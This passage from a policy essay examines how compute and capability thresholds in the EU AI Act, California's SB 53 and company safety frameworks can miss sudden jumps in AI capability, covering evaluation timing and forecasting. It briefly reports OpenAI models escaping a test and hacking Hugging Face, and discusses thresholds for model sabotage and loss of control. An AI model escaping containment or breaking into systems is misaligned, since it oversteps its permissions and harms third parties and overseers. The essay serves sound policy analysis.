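Nesov's figures also illustrate the blind zone. Nesov supposes that Fable 5, released in June, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since then cut the compute needed to about a third. A developer using those methods could now match Fable 5 with about 10^26 FLOP, which is California's threshold. With any further improvement in methods, a model as capable as Fable 5 would fall below the threshold.

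### Which laws still reach these models

A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would fall under the AI Act's presumption, since that is five times the European threshold. If training methods became five times as efficient, a developer could build an equally capable model without triggering the presumption. At the sixfold annual rate, that would take about 11 months. The Commission could then cover the new model only by designating it on other grounds, such as its capabilities.

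In California, the same model is not a "frontier model", but SB 53 also regulates companies. Anyone who has trained a frontier model is a frontier developer, and one with more than $500 million in annual revenue is a large frontier developer. Anthropic easily passes the revenue test. If Mythos or any other Claude model exceeded 10^26, Anthropic has to publish a safety framework and protect employees who report dangers. But the law requires a transparency report only for the release of a new frontier model, and companies must report only incidents that involve frontier models. These duties would not apply to most of the models Anthropic released in 2026.

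A company that kept every training run below 10^26 operations would not be a frontier developer under SB 53. Kaplan's forecast implies that such a company could still be among the leaders. The law's company-level coverage is therefore a backstop only while each leading company trains at least one model above that threshold.

McCandlish argues that the gap has already had consequences. During 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply, and IT之家 reports that McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold. Even with a lower threshold, the break-in might not have been reportable, because SB 53 treats loss of control over a frontier model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI,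 which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

The position in Europe was less clear. In August, Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the EU's rules might not cover the model OpenAI blamed. By October, Herbosch (2026) had concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the AI Act required OpenAI to report the incident, but might not require reports of similar incidents in future.

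### Does the frontier still need the most compute?

In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a spring 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, AI policy writer Dean Ball argues against compute thresholds by contrasting them with the size thresholds in banking law. Banks generally want to grow, so they have a reason to cross a size threshold despite the extra rules. AI developers already want to use less compute because it costs money. A compute threshold gives them another reason to find savings, and every saving makes the threshold a worse guide to capability.

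The extra incentive is probably strongest for developers close to the line, like the banks that clustered just under $50 billion. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run already has ample reason to economise. Some of Ball's evidence is also weaker than it looks. Ball cites a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about an eighteenth of the parameters. This shows that the Cohere model takes less compute to run, but it doesn't show that the model took less to train, because a small model trained on a great deal of text can use as much compute as a large one.

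Ball expected a fixed threshold of 10^26 to eventually cover much of the industry, as cheaper chips allowed small companies to reach it. But according to Anthropic's disclosure, at least one leading company has been releasing most of its models below that level, so the threshold can miss frontier models before it burdens small firms.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from autumn 2024, defends thresholds as a way to find dangers that have not yet appeared. At the time, the most capable language models were consistently those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in those models first. A regulator could set the threshold between GPT-4 and its expected successor, test every model above it, and raise it if the tests found nothing alarming. Without such a filter, governments would have to require expensive tests of thousands of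 models that foreseeably pose no danger, and start-ups would suffer most.

The disclosure weakens this defence but does not refute it. Within Anthropic, the largest models may still be the first to gain new capabilities. Mythos, which belongs to a larger family than any earlier Claude model, was the company's biggest recent jump in capability, and nothing in the disclosure places it below the 10^26 threshold. But compute may be a poor way to compare the capabilities of different companies' models. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals but has no access to their figures. If that is true, ranking models by compute would put Anthropic's too low. Outsiders cannot check this while other developers keep their compute totals secret.

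Heim and Koessler acknowledge that better methods weaken the link between compute and risk, but suggest that this might happen gradually. The past few years mostly support them, since no single model has delivered several years of progress at once. But even gradual change can be too fast for a legislature. At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of ten in the 15 months it might take to draft an amendment, pass it and bring it into force.

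### Moving the line

The simplest fix is to update the threshold. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and the Act lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. In California, the Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

It isn't obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. Heim and Koessler see better efficiency as a reason to lower it, but they also give reasons to raise it: experience may show that models of a certain size are harmless, and cheaper compute brings in more companies that would struggle to afford compliance. The choice depends on the threshold's purpose, and a single threshold can't serve both of the main ones for long. A regulator who wants to discover new dangers when they first appear needs to watch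 only the most advanced models and can raise the threshold as they grow, whereas covering every model with a known dangerous capability means lowering it as that capability takes less compute to produce.

Anthropic supported SB 53's compute threshold of 10^26 as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has called for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

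David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is too low. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that a draft bill written by Anthropic and circulating in Congress would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), the proposed threshold is about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models. McCandlish's disclosure came four days after the remarks in that article. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 are within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold.

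Sacks has a stronger argument about cost. Suppose an Nvidia H100 chip, with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second, runs at 40% of that speed and rents for $2 an hour. Training with 10^25 FLOP then takes about seven million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. A threshold that fell as training became more efficient would cover many more. A revenue test like SB 53's would exempt the start-ups, but it would also exempt a small company that used a major discovery to train a dangerous model.

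Regulators could also pass a law that lowers the threshold automatically each year, but they would have to predict the rate of progress. If they assumed a 2.5-fold yearly gain and the true gain was sixfold, the threshold would be almost six times too high after two years. Even a schedule based on the right average rate would fail to catch a sudden jump, which puts a year or more of progress into one model.

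### Changing what counts

Other fixes keep the threshold where it is and change which compute counts toward it. Heim and Koessler prefer to count only pretraining, partly because the established scaling laws describe only pretraining. The AI Act and SB 53 already count post-training too.

If a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, counting both only doubles the total. Capability can improve much more, up to the equivalent of the 20-fold increase in compute mentioned earlier. The Claude figures McCandlish reported include post-training, and most of the models were still below 10^26.

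A more ambitious option is to set the threshold in effective compute. This would exactly close the blind zone if the regulator knew k. Measuring k requires choosing a baseline method, training models with the old and new methods, and working out how much compute each needs for the same result. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, using methods two years newer than the baseline, has an effective compute of 6 × 10^25 FLOP if methods improve twofold a year, which is below a threshold of 10^26. If they improve sixfold a year, its effective compute is 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the threshold. A developer facing costly duties would argue for the lower estimate.

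Effective compute also loses much of the appeal of a simple count because it is harder to verify. A cloud company can confirm how many operations its chips performed, but it cannot tell how good the customer's training method is. Small experiments will also understate a new method's value in a large run if the method steepens the scaling curve. Heim and Koessler accept that effective compute tracks risk better than raw compute, but consider it much harder to measure.

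The threshold could instead count all of a company's computing, including experiments and synthetic data generation. McCandlish says that regulation should look beyond the size of a single training run, and a company-wide count would still cover an efficient leader like Anthropic. It would do little to catch a newcomer that learned of a discovery after others had paid for the research.

None of these totals includes the compute that a model uses after training. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) let frontier models use far more compute on each task than standard tests allow. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the higher limits changed the models' measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast frontier models seemed to be improving. Earlier AISI results, from March 2026, had suggested that modest limits understate what models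 can do in cyberattacks.

Transformer suggests that regulators could also take this compute into account, but a developer cannot know before release how much its customers will use. The total across all users mostly reflects a model's popularity. For a dangerous task, the relevant amount is how much compute a single determined user can apply, which rises as computing gets cheaper, even if the model never changes. A law could set a budget for each task and apply based on what the model can do within it, but determining that requires testing the model rather than counting operations.

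## How an evaluation becomes a trigger

A law that regulates models by what they can do needs a capability threshold, which is met when testers find a particular level of ability. It can cover capable models that fall below a compute threshold, because a test measures performance whether it came from more chips, better data or a new training method.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats capability thresholds as a compromise between compute thresholds and risk thresholds. Compute is easy to count but only loosely tied to danger. A regulator could instead limit risk itself, as aviation authorities do with the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. Those authorities know a great deal about how aircraft fail, but nobody has comparable data for AI, so most company safety frameworks use capability thresholds. These thresholds don't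 account for how people will use a model after its release, which also affects the harm.

### Three kinds of capability threshold

An absolute, domain-specific threshold is set at a specific harmful ability, regardless of what other models can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes one for models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. A jump in capability sets off this trigger only if it gives a model that ability and the tests are good enough to detect it.

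An absolute, general threshold is a fixed score on a capability index, such as 160 on Epoch's. It can catch a broad jump even if nobody predicted which dangers would come with it. But a model that excels at biology could get the same score as one that excels at programming, and a large gain in one narrow skill may hardly change it.

A relative threshold depends on the best current models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art, and calls for independent audits of the companies that build them. A definition like this never goes out of date and spares companies well behind the leaders, but the threshold rises as the best models improve.

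Suppose a law covers every model within 15 points of the best index score, which is about a year's progress at the recent pace. If the best model scores 160, the law covers models that score 145 or more. If a developer then releases a model that scores 168, the law covers it, but the cut-off rises to 153. Models between 145 and 153 are no longer covered, even though they are as dangerous as before. If the law instead used the record from twelve months earlier as its cut-off, the new model would leave the cut-off unchanged for a year and then raise it sharply.

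A relative threshold works for discovering new dangers but not for controlling known ones, because a model's ability to help make a weapon doesn't become harmless when better models come out.

### One threshold, from threat to obligation

Several steps separate a test score from a duty, and most of them leave room for choice. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, for novel chemical and biological weapons, is a well-documented example. In September 2026, Anthropic applied it to Claude Mythos 5.1, which it also released to the public, with stricter safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both describes the tests and the decision.

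The threat is a team with millions of dollars and well-trained staff trying to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic believes the main obstacle for such a team is a shortage of expertise, because it roughly estimates that only a few hundred people in the world have the necessary skills. A model therefore crosses the CB-2 threshold if it can replace one of these specialists throughout the project. A different view of the threat would have produced a different threshold. Anthropic last revised the definition in May 2026.

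Nobody can safely test this ability directly, so Anthropic chose tasks to stand in for it. It ran two automated tests with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. In one, the model uses a set of RNA sequences with measured values to predict the values of other sequences and design new ones that should score highly. In the other, it predicts whether modified versions of a harmless virus's outer shell will assemble correctly. Gene therapies use this virus to deliver DNA.

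Anthropic also asked specialists in fields such as virology and chemical defence to work through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate how much it helped. In a separate exercise, five biologists with doctorates were each paired with an expert in using language models. The pairs had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists.

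The automated tests have pass marks. The RNA task has two, both based on results Dyno had from 57 people at the leading edge of the American job market in machine learning for biology. The lower mark is the group's 75th percentile, and the higher is its best result. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower mark for both prediction and design, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human prediction score. For the virus task, the mark is the score of ESM-2, an existing model trained on protein sequences, when used in a simple way. Mythos 5.1 beat that score without access to ESM-2 or any training data.

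Passing these marks did not set off the trigger. Anthropic describes both tests as early indicators of skills that a weapons project would need but that would not be enough on their own. The decision therefore depended mainly on the human exercises, which have no pass mark. The biology experts gave the model's help a median score of 2 out of 4, which means that it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4, the score for insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert.

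The crop exercise came closer to the feared capability. Graders could not reliably tell the generalists' plans from the specialists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The specialists still did somewhat better overall, partly because they noticed technical problems that the model had missed. This is evidence that the model can make up for missing expertise, but expertise in plant disease is much more common than the kind CB-2 describes.

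Anthropic also chose how much time and help to give the model. For the RNA score it compared with human scores, it allowed two hours of tool use and one million tokens. In a separate run, it allowed 24 hours and two million tokens, and gave the model eight reports on an older model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure with this help, but Anthropic did not compare these results with the human scores because the human participants had not seen any earlier attempts. The experts mostly used an earlier version of the model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic suspects that this version's weaknesses were somewhat worse than the finished model's.

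Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold. It found that the model rarely had new ideas, went along with weak plans, sometimes misreported the scientific literature and presented guesses as firm figures. The judgement was already difficult in June, when Anthropic called it "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models.

In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what result would have triggered the threshold. He expects some model to eventually bring a step change, and doubts that this method would catch it in advance. Without a stated number, outsiders can't tell how large a jump from the current model would cross the threshold.

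Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to show that a model is far enough from the threshold, using the best evidence available at the time. It argued that fixed tests can miss new risks or set off the trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. A regulator would face the same problem, since a pass mark written into law in 2024 would refer to tests that are now too easy for the best models.

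The obligation is the last step. If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend at least its existing weapons safeguards to a wider range of uses. They include filters that block dangerous exchanges, checks on users who want exemptions, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic chose to extend the safeguards for both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, although it judged that neither model crossed the threshold.

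This precaution makes a mistaken judgement less dangerous, but it also means that the threshold did not determine what protection the public got. A company can relax a voluntary precaution whenever it likes. In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The model still refused dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, but no test result required the blocks or allowed the company to remove them.

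### Who decides at the companies

Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. They cover known weapons, novel weapons, AI systems in a position to carry out serious sabotage, and the automation of research. Anthropic is not sure whether its models have crossed the threshold for known weapons, so it treats the more capable ones as if they had.

The research threshold comes closest to a detector for jumps. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost would cross it. Anthropic would also consider it crossed if AI capabilities began to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so if methods and computing power together normally increased effective compute ninefold each year, the increase would become 81-fold.

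However, Anthropic counts a doubling only if the automation of research plausibly explains much of it. If human researchers discovered a scaling insight that doubled the pace, the threshold would not apply. This exclusion makes sense for Anthropic's aim of detecting AI that speeds up its own development, but it would be a serious gap in a law meant to catch jumps from any source. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledged in February that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of this threshold took more subjective assessments than it would like.

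Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decisions about risk. They need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, if their case rests heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. The policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The trust can also ask for a review, but otherwise outside review may depend on Anthropic first concluding that its own model has crossed the threshold.

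The consequences of crossing a threshold have also become less strict. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It says it cannot promise to follow the stricter recommendations alone, because a company that stopped would leave less careful rivals to set the pace. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

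The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Each area has a High threshold, for models that make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical threshold, for models that open up new ones. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, while one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

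The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and the risk that a model undermines human control. DeepMind runs tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels, and internal governance bodies then decide how to respond.

All three companies use mainly absolute, domain-specific thresholds and describe them in words instead of scores. They differ mainly in what happens once a model crosses one. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some frameworks list the safeguards the model then needs, while others call for a second assessment of how much risk remains with safeguards in place. The second approach adds another judgement between the test and the duty it triggers. In every case, the company that wants to release the model also decides whether the model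 has crossed the threshold.

### The capability route in European law

The AI Act uses its compute threshold as a proxy for capability. Under Article 51(1), a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard is relative, and the article sets no score, though it calls for appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks. A provider whose model meets the definition must notify the European Commission within two weeks, even if the model took little compute to train.

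The Commission can also designate a model itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data and compute, its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. Another criterion is the model's reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The annex gives no weights or pass marks, so the Commission has wide discretion. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

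In principle, this route covers a highly capable model that a compute threshold would miss. If a small company matched the best models with a tenth of the compute, its model would meet the definition immediately. But someone would have to notice. The company may not have run the relevant tests, or may dispute what they mean, and the panel can raise an alert only about a model it has evidence on. The definition also becomes harder to meet after a jump. If one developer's models became far more capable than the rest, its rivals' models would no longer match the most advanced ones, although those above the compute threshold would remain covered by the presumption.

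Capability thresholds appear again in the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the Act. It requires them to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers based on capabilities. At least one tier must be above what the model has reached, so that there is always a next threshold to watch for. The developer also makes the first judgement about the tiers, and the Commission's AI Office can challenge the result.

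Anthropic uses one compliance framework for the Code and California's SB 53, and it applied the CB-2 judgement under both that framework and its own policy. A voluntary company threshold has therefore become part of how Anthropic complies with the law. Anthropic still has much freedom in interpreting test results, as the same system card shows. In a test of automated influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy and measured persuasion against simulated people instead of real ones. Both objections are reasonable, but they meant that Anthropic did not treat a score in the threshold range as a trigger.

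### California and the federal government

SB 53 also leaves capability thresholds to developers. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains what thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities and how it assesses them. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, but it does not say what a model must be able to do before a duty applies. A company must follow the framework it publishes and faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so vague thresholds carry less legal risk than precise ones. These duties apply to frontier models, so models below the law's compute threshold are still not covered.

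*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by advisers to the state, calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary. It advises lawmakers to plan for replacing the metric a threshold uses, as well as updating the threshold's value.

The federal government took a different approach in June 2026. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order that month called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their launch.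 They did not return until July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

Some findings in Anthropic's published evaluations might have worried officials. Anthropic believed that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups with chemical and biological weapons, though it had not found that the model crossed the CB-2 threshold. Mythos 5 was also the most capable model the company had tested on cyber tasks, although it was only modestly better than Mythos Preview, from April, at skills such as writing attack code.

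The timing suggests that the launch prompted the government's action, but does not show which finding mattered, if any did. Officials may have known about the model's abilities beforehand, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company was releasing Mythos 5 to a small group of security organisations in collaboration with the US government. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose details of the framework. Developers therefore have little way of knowing which test result would lead to another withdrawal.

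The episode shows that a government can act within days when it doesn't have to prove that a model crossed a published threshold. That speed would be useful after a real jump in capability. But the episode is weak evidence that capability evaluations work as a legal trigger, because the public can't tell whether an evaluation triggered the action.

### What a test can register

The third premise is that evaluations register capability jumps. They have one clear advantage over a compute count, in that the testers of Mythos 5.1 did not need to know whether its abilities came from a larger model, better data or a new method. If a scaling insight had greatly improved its RNA designs, the scores would have risen.

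A trigger based on evaluations works only in the areas that someone tests. Anthropic says its research threshold concerns fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now, it assesses only AI research, where it expects models to be strongest and finds progress easier to measure. A sudden advance in robotics research could go unnoticed until it affected something Anthropic measures. Anthropic's policy also has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although the company uses other processes to test for cyber capabilities and restrict access because of them.

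New kinds of ability are even harder to evaluate. The Frontier Model Forum cites computer use and extended reasoning, which may need separate tests even when a model looks weaker on ordinary benchmarks. Subject experts then have to work out what the ability makes possible. Someone must therefore notice a new ability before anyone can write a test for it.

Developers also have to decide which models to test thoroughly, because trials with human experts are slow and expensive. In the sequence the Forum describes, a developer first uses general and scientific benchmarks to compare a new model with an older one that it considers safe. If the new model is clearly weaker, testing can usually stop. If not, the developer looks for bottlenecks, which are skills an attack needs to succeed, such as practical laboratory work. Only a model that seems to remove every known bottleneck needs a full simulation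 of the threat.

The sequence saves effort, but it can miss a jump at the first stage. The Forum accepts that two models may do equally well on general tests while one is much better in a narrow, dangerous area. Anthropic may also skip expensive trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because it expects the results to change nothing. That expectation is usually right, but it would be wrong if a model's capabilities jumped unexpectedly.

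Models that a company uses only internally raise the same difficulty. Anthropic includes them in its regular risk reports if it determines that they could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than models it has already covered. At a minimum, it must cover any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. For other internal models, the reporting duty begins only once the company suspects a greater risk.

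A law could remove some of this discretion by requiring every developer to run a short set of tests on every substantial model, but it would have to define "substantial". A compute cut-off would bring back the blind zone, while having no cut-off would burden thousands of small developers for little benefit. Regulators could instead wait for a release and test the models that attract attention. This is reasonable for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can withdraw it. Anyone can test a model whose parameters have been published, but its developer cannot recall the copies.

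## When the test is run: detection delay and safety margins

A regulator with a compute threshold can act on a training plan alone, because the developer can calculate in advance how much compute the run will use. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a training run will exceed 10^25 FLOP, even if the run has not started. A capability threshold requires a model to test. By the time testers have one, the developer has done at least part of the training, and the parameters are stored on computers where employees can use them and thieves might copy them.

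### From the training plan to the release

Pretraining a frontier model takes weeks or months, and testers can examine copies of the model that the developer saves along the way. These copies have not had post-training, so they follow instructions badly and usually score below what the finished model will achieve. Testers who wait for the finished model get a better measurement but have less time to act on it.

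| Stage | What testers can measure | What can already have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Planned compute, and forecasts from smaller models | Nothing |
| Pretraining | Loss, and quick tests of unfinished copies | Theft of an unfinished model |
| Post-training | Benchmarks and automated tests of dangerous capabilities | Theft of a nearly finished model |
| Internal use | Everything, including long trials with human experts | Sabotage by the model, misuse by staff, a sudden speed-up in research |
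| Release | The same, plus what outside researchers and customers discover | Misuse by customers |
| After release | Repeat tests with newer tools | Misuse that the original tests did not anticipate |

Many legal duties start only near the bottom of this table. The transparency report under SB 53 and the government's early access under the federal framework both come at release or shortly before it. Yet developers often have internal models stronger than anything they sell. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single step up at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when analysts add the scores of unreleased models. A regulator who tested only at release would have had later and weaker evidence than Anthropic's own staff.

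### How large a gain the margin can absorb

Suppose regulators fear the capability that goes with some score on an index, and act when a model comes within m points of it, where m is the safety margin. Testers examine the developer's best model at regular intervals. The trigger works in time only if

gain between two tests < m

In ordinary times the gain between tests is r × t, where r is the number of points the index rises in a year and t is the number of years between tests.

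If an index rises 15.5 points a year and models are tested quarterly, the ordinary gain between tests is 15.5 × 0.25, or about 3.9 points. If regulators fear a score of 170 and set a safety margin of 5 points, they act at 165. In the worst case, a model scores just under 165 and regulators don't act. Three months later the developer's best model scores just under 169, which sets off the trigger about 1.1 points below the feared score. At the usual pace, regulators then have a little under four weeks before a model reaches 170.

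Suppose a new method raises the best model's score by 8 points between the two tests, from just under 165 to almost 173. That is about the size of the step to Mythos Preview. By the time a test first sets off the trigger, the new model already has the feared capability. If the developer finished the model soon after the previous test, its staff may have been using it for most of the three months.

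An 8-point gain does not always use up the whole margin. A model that starts at 160 rises to 168, which leaves regulators 2 points of margin. The trigger comes too late only if the starting score is between 162 and 165. If every starting score in the 8 points below the action level is equally likely, the chance of that is three in eight. A 5-point margin therefore helps against jumps of this size but is not reliable.

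Monthly testing cuts the ordinary gain between tests to 1.3 points, but if one new model brings all 8 points, there is no intermediate model to test. The only way to break up that jump is to test the new model while it is still in training. Regulators could also widen the margin. A 5-point margin would apply the duties about four months before an average developer reached the feared score, and an 8-point margin about six months before. During those months, companies would pay for safeguards on models that cannot yet do what regulators fear.

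### Testing by effective compute and by the calendar

The first company frameworks had explicit rules for how often to test. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

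At the recent pace of progress, such tests would now fall at roughly the following intervals, assuming effective compute grows 24-fold a year, as estimated earlier, and the index rises 15.5 points over the same year.

| Increase in effective compute | Time it takes | Gain on the index |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI) | 2.6 months | 3.4 points |
| Fourfold (Anthropic) | 5.2 months | 6.8 points |
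| Sixfold (Google DeepMind) | 6.8 months | 8.7 points |

Of these, only OpenAI's interval would keep the ordinary gain within a 5-point margin. The other two companies would have depended on their three-month rules.

Effective compute includes gains in efficiency, so a rule based on it should in principle respond to a scaling insight. Suppose a developer's last model took 10^25 FLOP and its next run is the same size, but uses a method that is 16 times as efficient at that scale. Under a fourfold rule, a test is due a quarter of the way through the run and another at the end. But the developer has to know about the factor of 16. In the earlier example of a steeper scaling curve, a method that was 16 times as efficient in a very large run appeared only 1.6 times as efficient in a small trial. A developer that relied on the small trial would expect effective compute to rise by a factor of 1.6,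 and none of the three rules would require a test.

A calendar rule does not depend on an estimate of efficiency, so it still works when nobody has recognised a breakthrough. It limits how long a jump can go unnoticed, but not how large the jump can be. OpenAI's clause on breakthroughs covered the remaining case, where researchers know they have found something important but have not yet measured it.

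The companies have since moved away from fixed multiples. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold rule but lengthened the interval from three months to six, and its current policy relies on periodic risk reports. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers new frontier models before release, along with internal agents that substantially advance the frontier. DeepMind promises regular tests without naming a multiple. These rules are easier to follow, and they avoid arguments about how to measure efficiency. But they leave the developer to decide, before it has the test results, whether an advance is substantial enough to test.

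### Forecasting a model's abilities

An evaluation-based trigger could act as early as one based on compute if developers could predict a model's scores before training it. They have had some success. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and its success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. OpenAI still found some abilities hard to predict, such as performance on a reasoning task where larger models had done worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

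Meta used a similar method for its Llama 3 models in 2024. It first forecast how much probability the large model would assign to the correct answers on a science exam, then used older models to convert that figure into a percentage of questions answered correctly. The forecast covered a 10,000-fold range of compute and was only slightly too low.

Owen (2024), in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, checked the accuracy of such forecasts across many tasks. When Owen extrapolated to models with ten times the compute, forecasts of the average score on a set of difficult tasks missed by 6 percentage points, and forecasts for individual tasks missed by 18. Dangerous capabilities are mostly closer to individual tasks, since a regulator can learn little about a model's skill in virology from an average over many subjects. A forecast that might be 18 points out is useful for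 deciding when to prepare a test, but a developer could easily challenge a legal duty based on it.

These methods also assume that the developer trains the large model in the same way as the small ones. An insight that changes the training method breaks this assumption. With the scaling exponents used earlier, a developer that relied on its old curve would expect a loss of 0.50 from a run of a million times C₀, but would get 0.44. It could correct the forecast by training a new series of small models with the new method, which takes little compute compared with a frontier run. A regulator with last year's curve could not correct its forecast unless the developer shared the method. The effect of a new input, such as reinforcement learning, is even harder to forecast because at first nobody has a curve for it.

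Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) partly solved this problem in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They used about 100 public models from developers with different levels of efficiency, and predicted performance on complex tasks from scores on simpler ones instead of from compute. The method could predict how well GPT-4 would work as an agent from the results of weaker models. A gain in efficiency would not invalidate these forecasts, since the new model's scores on the simpler tasks would rise too. But the forecast can't be made until the new model exists and someone has measured those scores.

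Forecasters can also extend the trend across past models without knowing how developers train them, but their forecasts can be far off when the pace changes. *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth of METR's time horizon at about threefold a year in the older trend and about tenfold in the newer one, so someone who expected the older pace to continue for two years would have predicted a ninefold increase instead of a hundredfold one. Experts with more detailed knowledge have also been surprised. Mowshowitz writes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. By September, Anthropic's own estimate was at least 1.5.

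### Gains after the test

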